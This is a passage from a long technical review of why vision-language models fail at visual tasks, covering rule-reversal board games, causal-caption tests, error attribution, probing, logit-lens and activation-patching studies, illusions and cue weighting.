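*Denser Input, Worse Agent*, from the 2026 ICML conference, found weaknesses in both recognition and reasoning within one task. When models had to explore a space and keep track of it, those given images did worse than text-only models given written descriptions. The researchers traced part of the gap to errors about which way objects were facing, which only the models given images made. Both groups' representations of the space also drifted from turn to turn at similar rates, which a better vision encoder would not fix.

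### Changing the rules instead of the board

With board games, researchers can keep the picture identical and change only the reasoning required. Alam (2026), in *Beyond Perception Errors*, generated 300 finished positions for each of four games, including tic-tac-toe and Reversi, and asked 14 models who had won or lost. The player with more pieces wins ordinary Reversi, but the prompt for the reversed version explained that the player with fewer pieces wins. The models averaged 67.1% under the ordinary rules and 52.5% under the reversed ones, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.2, the best of them, fell from 88.0% to 76.4%. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better with the reversed rules.

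Alam then replaced "winner" and "loser" with the made-up words KAP and POM, told the models that the player with fewer pieces was KAP, and asked who was KAP. Accuracy under the reversed rules rose to 63.1%, close to the 65.4% under the ordinary rules. When Alam added that KAP meant a favourable outcome, accuracy fell back to 53.5%. The models could apply the unfamiliar rule as long as nothing connected it with winning. Here the language prior affected how the models applied the rules instead of how they read the picture. When Alam drew the boards in text characters instead of images, the gap between ordinary and reversed rules was still more than ten points, so the models didn't acquire the habit from pictures.

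One control asked directly about the board, for example which player had fewer pieces, without mentioning winning. The models averaged about 70%. If a model either reads a board correctly or guesses between the two players, this score means it read about four boards in ten. Misreading was therefore also common, but it affected both sets of rules equally.

*Seeing Without Understanding*, a study from the 2026 ICML conference, used games such as chess to separate three sources of error: misreading the board, failing to apply the rules, and failing to look ahead. When the models misread the board, they tended to shift neighbouring pieces in the same direction. This looks like an error in lining up a region of the board with the grid, because a model with no idea where the pieces were would scatter them. Even when the models read the board perfectly, they applied the rules wrongly. They were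 also much better at checking whether a completed move had been legal than at predicting whether a move was possible. Both tasks use the same rule, but prediction requires the model to work out a position it has not been shown. Stronger versions of the models and step-by-step instructions did not remove these problems.

Before these studies, *Are Large Vision Language Models Good Game Players?* (2025) had scored perception, rule-following and actual play separately in six games. *VS-Bench* (2025) did something similar for games with several players and concluded that the models read the state of the game well enough but reasoned poorly about strategy. *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (2026) compared the rankings of 13 models on the two abilities to see whether models that are good at one are also good at the other. It found a weak correlation of 0.34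 that was not statistically significant, and concluded that the abilities are largely independent. Thirteen models are too few to support that conclusion. By the usual approximation, the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.3 and 0.75, so the two abilities could still be quite strongly linked.

### When naming everything in the picture is not enough

Ordinary photographs have no reversed rules, but a benchmark can still be built so that recognising the objects is not enough to answer the questions. Many existing questions can be answered by recognition alone. One asks why a person in a photograph is holding on to a rope. Three of the four answers mention crossing train tracks, tying the rope to something or climbing over the boat. The photograph shows none of these, so a model can rule them out and choose the right answer, "to keep from being washed away", without considering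 why anyone would hold a rope. Weng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What's Missing in Vision-Language Models?*, checked 100 such "why" questions from a well-known benchmark and found that recognising objects and activities was enough to answer 46 of them.

Two tests, VQA-Causal and VCR-Causal, contain 1,947 and 3,511 images. Each image comes with pairs of sentences that mention the same things and differ only in the direction of cause. For a photograph of a woman in the rain, one sentence is "The woman's holding an umbrella is caused by the rain", and the other says that her holding the umbrella causes the rain. People chose the correct sentence 98% to 99% of the time. Most models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the best, LLaVA-1.6, scored 58.1% on VQA-Causal. In a separate test on the same images, nine of the models scored between 71.9% and 95.5% at picking the two true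 captions out of four, where the false ones changed an object or an activity.

Weng and colleagues conclude that the models recognise objects and activities but can't reason about causes. The tests do separate recognition from causal reasoning, but they show less about vision than they seem to, because text alone ought to be enough for many of the sentences. For example, nobody needs the photograph to know that umbrellas don't cause rain. The researchers included a text-only model, Vicuna, to confirm that text alone could not solve the tests, and it scored 50.9% and 56.0%. These low scores suggest that either Vicuna lacked the common sense or the method, which compared how likely the model was to answer "yes" to each sentence, failed to detect it.

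Nine of the models are image-caption matchers related to CLIP, not language models, and their scores depend on the wording. NegCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to be sensitive to word order, was right 60% to 70% of the time with phrases such as "is caused by", which put the effect first, but only 26% to 39% with phrases such as "leads to", which put the cause first. A matcher that simply preferred sentences starting with the woman would produce this pattern and average about 50% across the two kinds of phrase, so a score at chance level doesn't necessarily mean that the model was guessing.

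The researchers blame the training captions. Only 0.08% of about 5.2 million captions sampled from one large training collection contained a causal expression. Further training on pairs of correct and reversed sentences raised NegCLIP's score from 50.9% to 61.5% on VQA-Causal, and from 51.3% to 57.4% on the other test, which it had not trained on. All the models in the study are small or old. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably get the umbrella right, but these tests can't show whether they still confuse cause and effect in less obvious scenes.

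### Finding the step where an answer went wrong

The experiments so far compare averages over many questions. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, instead tried to identify the cause of each wrong answer. Their questions need both recognition and knowledge, such as what area the insect in a photograph is native to. They first replaced every photograph with a white rectangle and dropped any question that at least one of their four open models could still answer.

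For each remaining question, Vo and colleagues checked whether the model recognised what was in the photograph. Shown a pale tussock moth, it had to say yes to that name and no to three others of the same general kind. If it failed, they classed the error as an unknown entity. If it passed but had answered the original question wrongly, they asked again with the name in the question, such as "What area is the pale tussock moth native to?" If the model now answered correctly, it had the fact but had not retrieved it from the photograph, which they call an unrecallable fact. If it was still wrong, they classed the fact as unknown.

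On animals and plants, the models answered at most 20.8% of the questions correctly. Unknown facts made up 51% to 64% of all cases, depending on the model, unrecallable facts 13% to 21%, and unknown entities 6% to 26%. On celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, the models answered up to 34.9% correctly, and unknown facts made up about 37%. Most of the errors thus came after the model had recognised what was in the picture. (The researchers had a separate category for images too poor to recognise, but they made those images themselves by blurring and shrinking clear ones, so it can't show how common the problem is.)

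"Unrecallable" may be too strong a word. Confirming the right name is easier than producing it. A model that confirms "pale tussock moth" might have come up with only "some kind of moth" by itself, in which case it failed to recognise the insect in the sense that matters for the question. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that a model may pass the check with too coarse an idea of the thing, and that their labels are not the true causes of the errors.

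The labels do have a practical use. The researchers trained classifiers to predict the type of failure from the model's internal activity before it answered, and had GPT-5 supply the matching help: a repaired image, the name, a reworded question or the missing facts. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 points. Much of the gain came from GPT-5's knowledge, since supplying missing facts accounted for the largest share in most cases. But rewording a question to include the name the model had given also helped, without adding any facts.

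An easier way to attribute errors is to have another model read the record and name the main cause. *AtariBench* (2026) did this for 106 failures in Atari video games. The judge attributed 38.7% to misjudged motion, 25.5% to decisions and control, 17.9% to spatial relations and 14.2% to visual perception. These shares depend on how the judge separated the categories. Misjudging where a ball will land could be a failure to see its position, compare two frames or predict its path, and the judge had to choose one. The researchers say the shares do not measure how much each kind of failure hurt the player's performance. Vo and colleagues avoid part of this problem by changing the question and checking whether the answer changes.

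### What a description has already decided

All of these methods treat recognition and reasoning as two steps and let an experimenter supply the correct input between them. But whoever writes a correct description has to decide what to include. In the dinner-table example, "eight chairs, six people sitting" leaves out the tablecloth, the food and the faces because the writer knew the question was about seats. Deciding that the chairs matter is part of solving the problem, and in some problems it is the hardest step. A model that is given the description skips that step, so the 10 points that remain are an underestimate of its trouble with reasoning.

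A description written without the question in mind has the opposite fault, since it may omit the detail that decides the answer. Qiao and colleagues tested the effect by comparing two conditions. In one, the describer got a general instruction. In the other, the reasoner first read the question, without the image, and told the describer what to look for. With this guidance, GPT-4o's score rose from 48.4% to 54.5%, and on questions about fine detail from 41.6% to 51.6%. In the three-condition arithmetic, those six points would move from "lost in what the model wrote down" to "answered correctly", although the model's ability to recognize what was in the image had not changed. Not every model gained in every subject, and Gemini Pro's score on science and technology fell by four points.

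Where people look also depends on what they want to know. Someone who wants to know whether a couple are quarrelling looks at their faces, and someone deciding where to sit looks at the chairs. Reasoning can come before recognition. H.J.A. tried to reason out what the carrot was, and a radiologist who knows that a patient has had a fall looks for a fracture in particular places.

Some pictures can't be described adequately in words. A description works fairly well for the garage photograph, but a tangle of ropes or a scatter of dots can be put into text only as a list of coordinates. That list gives the model measurements that a person looking at the picture doesn't have, and it turns the question into a geometry exercise. The model's score then measures how well it does geometry, not how well it would reason if it saw the ropes clearly.

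The three conditions are still useful. They work best when a short text contains everything needed to answer the question, as with the positions of a few objects on a plain background. In other cases, the size of each share depends partly on who wrote the description.

### Models that crop, zoom and draw

Many recent models can run code while they reason, and use it to crop and enlarge part of a picture, trace an outline, or draw a line and inspect the result. They reason about where to look, look, and then reason from what they find. Because recognition and reasoning alternate, an experimenter has no single point at which to swap in a correct description of the picture.

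On ConceptARC, Python raised o3's accuracy on pictures from 5.6% to 29.2%, while its accuracy on digits stayed about the same (77.1% without Python and 75.6% with it). Extra reasoning effort without Python made no difference to the picture score. With Python, Beger and colleagues observed, o3 spent the extra effort mostly on running more code, often using standard image-processing software that helped it find the grid. The other two models gained less than two points each from the same tools. Code helped even more on ActiveVision, the test with the tangled ropes, where in July 2026 it took Claude Fable 5 from solving almost no items to solving about half.

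When a model can write programs or crop images, it isn't obvious whether these tools improve its recognition or its reasoning. A program that counts connected patches of red pixels does part of the recognition, and a program that tries every path through a maze does part of the reasoning. The model decides to write the program and, when it is careful, checks the result. One way to partly control for this would be to give one model the crops that another chose. Both would then reason from the same views, so any difference in accuracy would not come from where each chose to look.

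Giving a model more visual information doesn't help if the model uses it badly. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on vision-language models a simulator that could generate a picture of what would happen next, roughly as a person imagines a chess move before making it. Some agents used the simulator less than 1% of the time. Agents misused its predictions in about 15% of cases, and their performance sometimes fell by up to 5% when the simulator was available.

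## What the model registers from the image but does not use

A model can also fail to use information it took from the picture. Suppose a vision-language model is shown a photograph of a banana recoloured blue and, when asked what colour the banana is, answers "yellow". The blue may never have reached the language model in a form it could use, or it may have, and the model answered "yellow" anyway. The answer is the same in both cases. Neurologists had a similar problem with D.B., the patient who said he saw nothing when a light appeared, and they learned what he had registered by pressing him to guess. When a model's weights are published, researchers can investigate more directly by recording and altering the activity inside it, layer by layer.

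### Probes, the logit lens and patching

After each layer, a language model holds a list of several thousand numbers for every token, including the image tokens. Write h for one of these lists. To look for blue, a linear probe, the simple classifier that researchers train on such lists, computes

score = w · h + b,

which multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. A positive score means "blue". Researchers fit the weights on one set of pictures and measure the probe's accuracy on another. A weighted sum can't do much work by itself, so a successful probe owes most of its success to the activity.

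Probes can still succeed for the wrong reason. Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, trained probes to report properties of one labelled node in a diagram. On some patches the probes scored almost perfectly by responding to whatever colour the patch contained, without locating the node. The researchers fixed this by adding diagrams without the node and requiring the probe to report that it was missing. A probe's failure is also hard to interpret, because the information may be present in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

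The logit lens, which goes back to a 2020 blog post, needs no training. At the last layer, a model normalises h and multiplies it by a matrix W that gives every word in the vocabulary a score, or logit. The logit lens applies the same step to an earlier layer ℓ:

score of word t after layer ℓ = W_t · norm(h_ℓ).

The highest-scoring word at each layer is the answer the model would most likely give if it stopped there. For the banana, researchers can follow the scores of "blue" and "yellow" from layer to layer.

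Neither method shows whether the model uses the information researchers read from its activity, so they test this with activation patching. They run the model on a yellow banana and record its activity at some layer, then run it on the blue banana and replace that layer's activity with the recording. If the answer changes from "blue" to "yellow", the activity at that layer helped to produce the answer.

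### The blue in a blue banana

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, applied all three methods to ten open models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Their 493 colour pictures are altered to show objects in an unusual colour (counterfactual images), and each has a counterpart in the usual colour. With the logit lens, they found that the colour in the image overtook the usual colour, on average, between 36% and 71% of the way through the layers, depending on the model.

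At the last layer, the image colour was usually ahead, in 58% of the pictures for the smaller InternVL2, the weakest model, and in 96% for LLaVA-OneVision. The share was higher for larger versions of the weaker models, rising to 87% for InternVL2 and from 75% to 96% for Qwen2-VL.

To find out why the models sometimes answered against the picture, the researchers measured the distance between each model's activity for the blue banana and its activity for the yellow one, before the two colours changed places. If a model had failed to register the blue when it answered wrongly, the distance should be smaller in those cases. It was about the same, with the average distance in successes divided by the average in failures lying between 0.81 and 1.20. The difference was not statistically significant in six of the ten models, and in three others the distance was larger in the failures. Only the smaller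 LLaVA-1.5 had a significantly smaller distance in its failures, as poor registration predicts.

Linear probes on seven of the models gave the same result. The researchers scored them by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random picture with the property above a random one without it, so 0.5 is guessing. The AUC was between 0.865 and 1.000 a tenth of the way through the language model, and at least 0.987 halfway through. The probes' average confidence differed by no more than 0.022 between pictures where the model answered with the colour in the image and those where it did not. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models register the colour equally well either way, and that the errors arise when the model chooses between the image and the language prior.

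The evidence for this is good but not conclusive. The researchers note that probes trained on specific colour labels would test more directly whether the models had registered the colour or something that goes along with it, such as a trace of the editing. The division into successes and failures is also uncertain, because it depends on which colour scored higher at the last layer. For the smaller InternVL2, the image colour scored higher in 58% of pictures. But when the researchers scored that model's actual answers on 293 of the pictures, it gave the image colour 83.6% of the time, so many of its "failures" were probably correct answers.

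Across seven models, the gap between the two colours' scores at the last layer predicted how often each model succeeded (rank correlation 0.85), but the distance between the activities did not (0.20). The second result is more informative, because much of the first correlation is built in. A model succeeds when the image colour has the higher score at the last layer, which usually happens more often when the average gap is larger. For individual pictures, too, the strength of the registered difference predicted the outcome barely better than chance (AUC 0.528).

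If the model registers the blue but answers with the usual colour, strengthening the blue signal should raise accuracy, and it did, slightly. The researchers computed the average difference in the model's activity between unusual and usual colours, and added it to that activity while the model answered. At the best layer for each of three models, this or a more selective version of it raised accuracy by 2.0 to 3.8 points. For InternVL2, the best layer was the third of 32. At the layer where the two colours changed places, the gain was 0.3 points or less, apparently because a small change there comes too late to make much difference.

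### Familiar illusions with the trick removed

Researchers can't record the activity of commercial models, but they can change the picture and see whether the answer changes with it. Sun, Li and colleagues did this with 27 classic illusions in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (January 2026). In one of them, the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because large circles surround one and small circles surround the other. Models often answer correctly that the circles are equal. The researchers then made the circles truly unequal, by an amount people notice.

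Each question came in two opposite forms ("Are they the same?" and "Are they different?"). A picture counted as correct only if both answers were right, so random guessing would score 25%. GPT-5 scored 91.72% on the original illusions and 4.45% on the altered ones. It kept answering that the circles or lines were equal, and its accuracy on the altered ones stayed between 0% and 5% no matter how strong the alteration was. Averaging the two scores gives 48%, which looks like guessing and hides this pattern.

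GPT-5 may have been unable to make out the differences. To check, Sun and colleagues removed the parts of each picture that cause the illusion, such as the surrounding circles, and kept the shapes to compare. On these control pictures GPT-5 scored 96.55% when the shapes matched and 52.24% when they didn't, a drop of 44 points compared with 87 for the illusions. So it missed many differences even in plain pictures, and the familiar illusion roughly doubled the drop. For Claude Opus 4.1 the two drops were about equal. Qwen2.5-VL-3B had a far larger drop on the control pictures than on the illusions, mostly because it already did poorly on the original illusions, and it gave the same answer to both forms of a question nearly half the time. The researchers conclude that different model families keep giving the same answer for different reasons, including recall of a known illusion in GPT-5 and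 weak vision in the smaller Qwen models.

The researchers also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. On the size illusions, GPT-5's accuracy on altered pictures rose by 64 points, which the researchers take as proof that the model could use the visual evidence. But its accuracy on the original pictures fell by 84 points. A model that had started comparing the circles would have been right about both sets of pictures. GPT-5 seems mostly to have changed its default answer from "the same" to "different".

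Models newer than GPT-5 have the same tendency. For *Seeing is Believing* (2026), Ma, Zhuang and colleagues collected 4,500 images of rare but possible things. In one, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum that comes to 114. When asked what he wrote, most models answered 114. Because models differ in what they assume, the researchers first asked each model every question without the image. Among the questions a model got wrong this way, they counted how often it gave the same wrong answer after receiving the image. GPT-5.5 did so 26% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 29% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 30%.

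The errors follow the prior even more closely than these figures suggest. GPT-5.5 answered 69.9% of the same questions correctly, and in nearly nine out of ten of its errors it repeated its blind answer. Each question has four options, so an error unrelated to the prior would match the blind answer only one time in three. The proportions are almost the same for the other two models. Ma and colleagues write that larger models are not reliably better, although in each of their six open families the largest model kept its blind answer less often than the smallest.

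### Weighing a picture against a sentence

In these tests the picture is clear, and the model should simply believe it. When a picture is blurred or a sentence is vague, the right amount of trust lies somewhere in between, and psychologists have a standard way to calculate it. Suppose an observer has two cues to the same quantity, with typical errors σ_image and σ_text. An ideal observer gives the image the weight

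w = (1/σ_image²) / (1/σ_image² + 1/σ_text²)

and gives the text the rest. If the typical error is 0.02 for the image and 0.04 for the text, the image gets a weight of 0.8. The experimenter makes the cues disagree slightly and reads the weight off the answer. If the image puts a marker at 0.40, the text puts it at 0.50 and the observer answers 0.42, the weight on the image was 0.8.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports this experiment, run in September 2026 on six open models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A picture showed a marker on a ruled line, at six levels of blur and noise, and a sentence gave the marker's position as an exact value or as a range, in six widths. Xie and Alanwar estimated each model's errors from each cue alone, calculated the ideal weights and compared them with the weights the model used. A slope of 1 would mean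 that the model's weights changed with the cues' reliability exactly as the ideal observer's do, and a slope of 0 that they did not change with it at all.

All six models adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, with slopes from 0.11 for Phi-4-multimodal to 0.82 for Qwen3-VL-32B. The result depends somewhat on how one models the sentence. Treating the stated range as a bell curve instead of a flat interval raises the best slopes to 0.99 and the worst to 0.23.

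The averages also don't show how the models reached their answers. Between 39% and 78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the stated range. An average weight of 0.3 on the image may therefore mean that a model copied the sentence in seven trials out of ten and read the ruler in the other three. When the researchers removed the ruler, which made the position harder to judge but left it visible, five of the models gave the image almost no weight (0.00 to 0.07, where the ideal was 0.02 to 0.20).

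The same researchers recoloured objects in ordinary photographs, for example turning a banana purple, then asked about "the banana inside the box" or "the object inside the box". Naming the banana in the same picture lowered the probability of reporting the colour in the image by 0.04 to 0.09, depending on the model. This effect is small, since the models reported the altered colour on 64% to 79% of the clear photographs. As the researchers drained colour from the photographs, the noun's effect grew relative to that of the remaining colour in five of the six models.

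Whether a model learns to use a cue depends on whether training required it. Xie and Alanwar tested this with robot policies, which are models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In scenes where ten different tasks were possible, one policy carried out a swapped instruction 97% of the time. In scenes where the arrangement of objects had always revealed the task during training, it did so 0% to 1% of the time. The researchers then trained two copies of another policy, one of them with a coloured square identifying the task painted into every training frame. With a misleading square present, that copy followed the written instruction 92% of the time, against 93% for the copy trained without squares. The instruction already predicted the right movements, so the policy had little need to connect the square to the task. The same could happen to visual details when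 the words of a question already predict the answer.

### Where the information goes missing

An object's direction of motion is a good case for tracing where a model loses information, because it is simple and models are surprisingly bad at it. In *Which Way Did It Move?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) made short videos of a single object moving left, right, up or down. LLaVA-Video-7B, which receives a video as a series of frames, chose the right direction out of four in 27.6% of cases, and even Gemini 2.5 Flash reached only 53.5%. The researchers trained a probe at each stage of LLaVA-Video.

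| Where the researchers looked | Accuracy on direction |
|---|---|
| Output of the vision encoder | 99.8% |
| After conversion into image tokens | 96.5% |
| Image tokens inside the language model | 98.1% |
| Position from which the model produces its answer | 95.3% |
| The model's own answers | 27.6% |
| Random guessing | 25.0% |

The information about direction was present throughout, including at the last position, but it did not determine the answer. Lee and colleagues think the model fails to connect the direction with the option that names it. They shuffled the options for every question, so "left" might be A in one and C in the next. The model also failed when it had to describe the direction in its own words, so the multiple-choice format does not explain the failure.

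Probe accuracy doesn't prove that the model could use the signal, but a training experiment came close to proving it. The researchers froze the vision encoder and the language model's original weights, and trained only the projector and small add-on modules on 100,000 synthetic videos. Accuracy on new videos of the same kind rose from 27.6% to 99.7%. The encoder hadn't changed, so it must already have been supplying enough information.

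On videos with photographed objects and real backgrounds, the trained model did worse, and a gap reappeared between what a probe could read and what the model answered. Lee and colleagues found that the internal signal for "left" or "up" was of the same kind as on the simple videos, but weaker. Restoring its strength recovered much of the lost accuracy. Because this was an intervention, it shows that the signal contributes to the answer, at least after this training.

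Yoshida and colleagues found a similar problem with arrows in diagrams. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B diagrams of five labelled nodes with arrows between them. The model gave an arrow's colour correctly 80.6% of the time but its direction only 53.9% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Probes could still recover the direction from the model's activity. This gap is less striking than the one with the videos, because the researchers counted a property as readable if a probe beat chance at all. For the image, they also took the best result among many patches, which will exceed chance a little through luck.

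To check whether the model used the properties that probes could read, the researchers replaced the activity of the patches where a probe could read them with average, uninformative activity, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from overwriting the same number of random patches. For the shape of a node, overwriting these patches at the encoder's last layer lowered accuracy by 55.7 points more than overwriting random ones, so the model did rely on them. For the direction of an arrow, the test was inconclusive, because the model's answers were already close to chance and accuracy had little room to fall. This difficulty is general, since removing information that a model does not use does not change its answers.

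In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026), Genpei Zhang of the University of Wisconsin–Madison blurred the region of each image that the question was about and measured how much the model's probabilities for its next word changed. Across six open models and three benchmarks, these probabilities hardly changed on 40% to 97% of the samples. Zhang then used 83 of these samples to train a probe on each model's vision encoder to tell blurred pictures from clean ones. The probes were right 72% to 79% of the time, while blurring changed the models' top answer in only 2% to 11% of cases.

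Zhang describes this as a path from encoder to output that is "simply silent". But he chose those 83 samples because one of the models had barely reacted to the blur, which partly explains why changes were rare. An unchanged answer can also be correct, since someone asked whether there is a dog in a photograph should still say yes when the dog is blurred. On one of the benchmarks, which asks whether an object is present, Qwen3-VL was wrong on 10.5% of the fifth of its answers least sensitive to the blur and on none of the most sensitive fifth. The least sensitive answers were therefore more likely to be wrong, but most were still right.

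### A line that everyone extends too low

*Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues, November 2026) used an illusion too little known for models to have read much about it. A short slanted line sits inside a circle at the lower left, and eleven dots run down the right edge. If extended, the line would hit the top dot. Only six of 131 people chose that dot, and the average choice fell between the fourth and fifth dots from the top. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 Instant, erred in the same direction. They named the right dot in 2 of 299 trials.

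In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the only model the researchers examined internally, the vision encoder encoded the answer. A probe recovered the line's angle to within about 2 degrees and the dot it pointed to with an error of less than one dot, while the model's answers were off by four to six dots. The logit lens showed the correct answer, "1", ranked first in the middle layers with a probability of 0.40 to 0.50, before "5" displaced it in the last third of the layers. Telling the model that the picture was an illusion, telling it to ignore prior knowledge and trying 390 different introductions did not move its answer towards the right dot, but giving it the answer or a hint about it did.

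The researchers suggest that models have absorbed a human bias from the way people describe what they see, but the results fit about as well with a simpler explanation, that some models may default to a middle number. They scored the illusion from 0 for the right answer to 10 for the opposite end, so a model that always named the middle dot would score exactly 5. Three of the five models scored 4.91, 4.95 and 5.17. Qwen2.5-VL-32B answered about "5" on average whether it had to count from the top or from the bottom, which looks more like a default number than a misjudged line because the fifth dot from the top and the fifth from the bottom are different dots.

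The digit "1" in the middle layers is ambiguous for a similar reason. The only picture used had the first dot as its correct answer, so "1" could be a common provisional guess for any question that needs a digit. The researchers also had the model complete the phrase "The topmost dot is the", and "1" stayed the top prediction to the end, but the words alone determine that completion. Watanabe and colleagues say that future experiments should put the correct dot in the middle of the column. The researchers trained the probes on 68 varied pictures, so the evidence that the encoder registers the line is stronger than the evidence about where the information about the line is lost.

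### Two ways to ignore a picture

In the motion and dot studies, the model has visual information that it doesn't use, but it has none when it describes an image that nobody supplied, as in the Stanford group's experiments. *Mirage Probes* proposes that there are two kinds of these mirages. In one, the model answers from the wording of the question and ignores vision. In the other, it builds up internal activity resembling that for a real picture and answers from that. The words "evidence of pneumonia" would then be enough to produce something like the activity for a chest X-ray showing pneumonia.

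The researchers compared the replies that two open models gave with and without the image. If the two had the same answer and similar wording, they labelled the reply with the image mirage-like. If the model said without the image that it needed one, they labelled the reply with the image genuine. They reworded each question four times, which sometimes moved a model's reply from one category to the other, and trained probes on the resulting pairs. On radiology questions, probes on the models' main stream of activity distinguished mirage-like from genuine replies 72% to 75% of the time, compared with about 60% for a classifier that saw only the text of the replies. On two other benchmarks, the probes scored between 57% and 68%.

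The case for two kinds of mirage rests on that difference between benchmarks. GPT-5-mini judged that 98% of the mirage-like radiology cases came from questions nobody could answer without the image, compared with 58% and 50% on the other two benchmarks. For one model, the wording of the questions also made the correct answer less likely on the radiology benchmark but more likely on the others. So mirages on radiology questions can't come mainly from informative wording, and the researchers infer that they come from invented visual content.

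The paper presents this as a hypothesis, and it is plausible. If separating questions by whether a person would need the image had put one kind of mirage in each group, the probes should have improved, but they did not. The labels are also indirect, because a model may read from the picture the same answer that it would have guessed. Still, if the hypothesis is right, removing guessable questions from training data would do little about the second kind of mirage.

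### Why two patching experiments disagree

The studies so far mostly show that models contain information their answers don't reflect. Patching should reveal whether that information affects the answers, but two papers from 2026 seem to contradict each other. When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues overwrote a model's activity for a blue banana with its activity for a yellow one, at every position in one layer, 60% to 84% of the answers changed from the image colour to the usual one. *Encoded but Disconnected* (Genpei Zhang, 2026) reports almost no effect from patching three open models, including LLaVA-1.5, which both studies tested. Zhang had also examined the models' errors on yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. In 68% to 91% of those errors, the logit lens showed the correct answer ranked first in some middle layer.

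An obvious difference is that Zhang patched one position at a time, either the first token, the last image token or the last word of the question. When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched only the last position, 0% to 1% of the answers changed. Patching only the text tokens changed 0% to 2%, while patching only the image tokens changed 51% to 84%. So at the depth they tested, the colour was still spread across the image tokens. If researchers overwrite only the last position, later layers can read "blue" from the image tokens again. We would therefore expect Zhang's null result from patching single positions, whether or not the middle layers matter.

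The high rate for full-sequence patching is expected. The two runs share the same question and differ only in the picture, so overwriting every position gives the remaining layers what they would have received from a yellow banana. A model that can name the colour of a yellow banana will then answer "yellow". The comparison between image tokens and text tokens is more informative, because it shows that the answer "blue" depends on the image tokens. However, the patch turned correct answers into wrong ones, so the comparison does not explain why a model sometimes answers "yellow" when the image tokens contain blue.

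An even more important difference is Zhang's choice of donors, the examples that supplied the replacement activity. He wanted to turn wrong answers into right ones, and he took the activity from examples the model had answered correctly. To avoid simply passing on a donor's own answer, he used only donors whose correct answer was the opposite of the one he hoped to produce. Suppose a photograph contains a dog and the model wrongly answers "no". The donor is then an example where the model rightly answered "no". If activity in the middle layers drives the answer, the donor's activity should push the model towards "no", which it was already answering. So the experiment would probably have found no effect even with every position patched.

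It is also doubtful that the middle layers drew the true answer from the photograph. When a model wrongly answered "no", its middle layers favoured "yes" in 95% to 100% of cases. When it wrongly answered "yes", they favoured "no" in fewer than 5%. They therefore leaned towards "yes" in nearly every error, whatever the photograph contained, and were correct when the true answer was yes. Adding the middle layers' scores back to the final ones corrected 86% of one group of LLaVA's errors, but a general push towards "yes" would also correct such errors. Zhang reports that neither this remedy nor his other one, a change to the prompt, raises accuracy across a whole benchmark.

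He found one exception to the null result. In InternVL3, replacing the output of a single attention head, a small component of one layer, changed 26% of the answers. The head attended almost entirely to its own position and did not encode "yes" or "no". Random noise of the same size changed 14%, so part of the effect may come from the disturbance alone.

Zhang writes that a finer method of patching could reopen the question. A direct test would keep the picture of the blue banana and change the wording of the prompt. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues asked three models about the same pictures in eight wordings, and for 18% of the pictures on average, the colour the models named depended on the wording. This gives pairs of runs on the same picture, one ending in "blue" and the other in "yellow". Patching the image tokens from the "blue" run into the "yellow" run would show whether the picture's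 representation was at fault. If the answer stayed "yellow", the next step would be to patch the text positions.

### Models that nobody outside can probe

These studies probed and patched only open models, most of them with 2 to 32 billion parameters. The largest, Qwen2-VL-72B, favoured the image colour in 96% of the altered pictures. In it and the other two larger models, the image tokens carried the whole effect of patching. Bigger models may thus have the same weakness but show it less often, at least for colour. Outsiders can test Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 only by their answers, because the developers do not publish the weights. GPT-5.5 tends to repeat its blind answer, and GPT-6 Astra read "cirto" as "Grito". Both results fit the idea that the prior can override the picture, but they fit a blurry registration of the letters just as well, since a model with an unclear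 reading does best to rely on what is likely.

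## Whether models reason from the picture or from words about it

Many of the failures described so far would make sense if a vision-language model named what it recognises in a picture and then inferred the answer from the names, as a text-only model would. For the garage photograph, it would name "people", "suitcases" and "car", then reason only from those words.

Written as a formula, the hypothesis is

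p(y | V, Q) = p_text(y | n(V), Q),

where V is the picture, Q the question, y the answer, n(V) the names the model attaches to the picture, and p_text the probabilities of a model that only reads. The names need not appear in the reply. They may exist only as internal activity that resembles the activity for the corresponding words.

The hypothesis is only interesting if the names in n(V) are roughly what a person would put in a caption, such as objects, activities and simple relations like "on the table". If n(V) can be any text, the hypothesis can't be wrong, because a long enough list of positions and colours reproduces any picture exactly.

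If a model reasons only from words about the picture, two pictures with the same caption should get the same answer. The model should do well when the answer follows from the names of things in the picture, and no better than guessing when it depends on something captions leave out. Giving the model a caption should have the same effect as giving it the picture. Once the model has written down what it recognised, replacing the picture should not change the rest of its reasoning.

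### The same grid as characters and as squares

Levental (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?*, tested whether models do better with things they can read. Levental made two images of each of fifteen 15-by-15 grids, one in typed characters (a dot for an empty cell and a # for a filled one) and one with black squares on white. Each grid had 24 to 94 of its 225 cells filled. Because both versions were images, both went through the vision encoder. Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Thinking had to copy the grids out as text without running code.

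Accuracy over all cells is a poor measure here. About 60 cells per grid were filled on average, so a reply that left every cell empty would be right 73% of the time. Levental therefore also reports F1, which combines precision (the share of the cells a model marked as filled that were filled) and recall (the share of the filled cells that it marked). Claude's F1 was 83.4% for the characters and 29.6% for the squares. ChatGPT's fell from 84.0% to 39.2% and Gemini's from 62.8% to 28.7%. When Claude marked a cell as filled in the squares version, it was right 34.5% of the time, compared with about 27% for marks placed at random.

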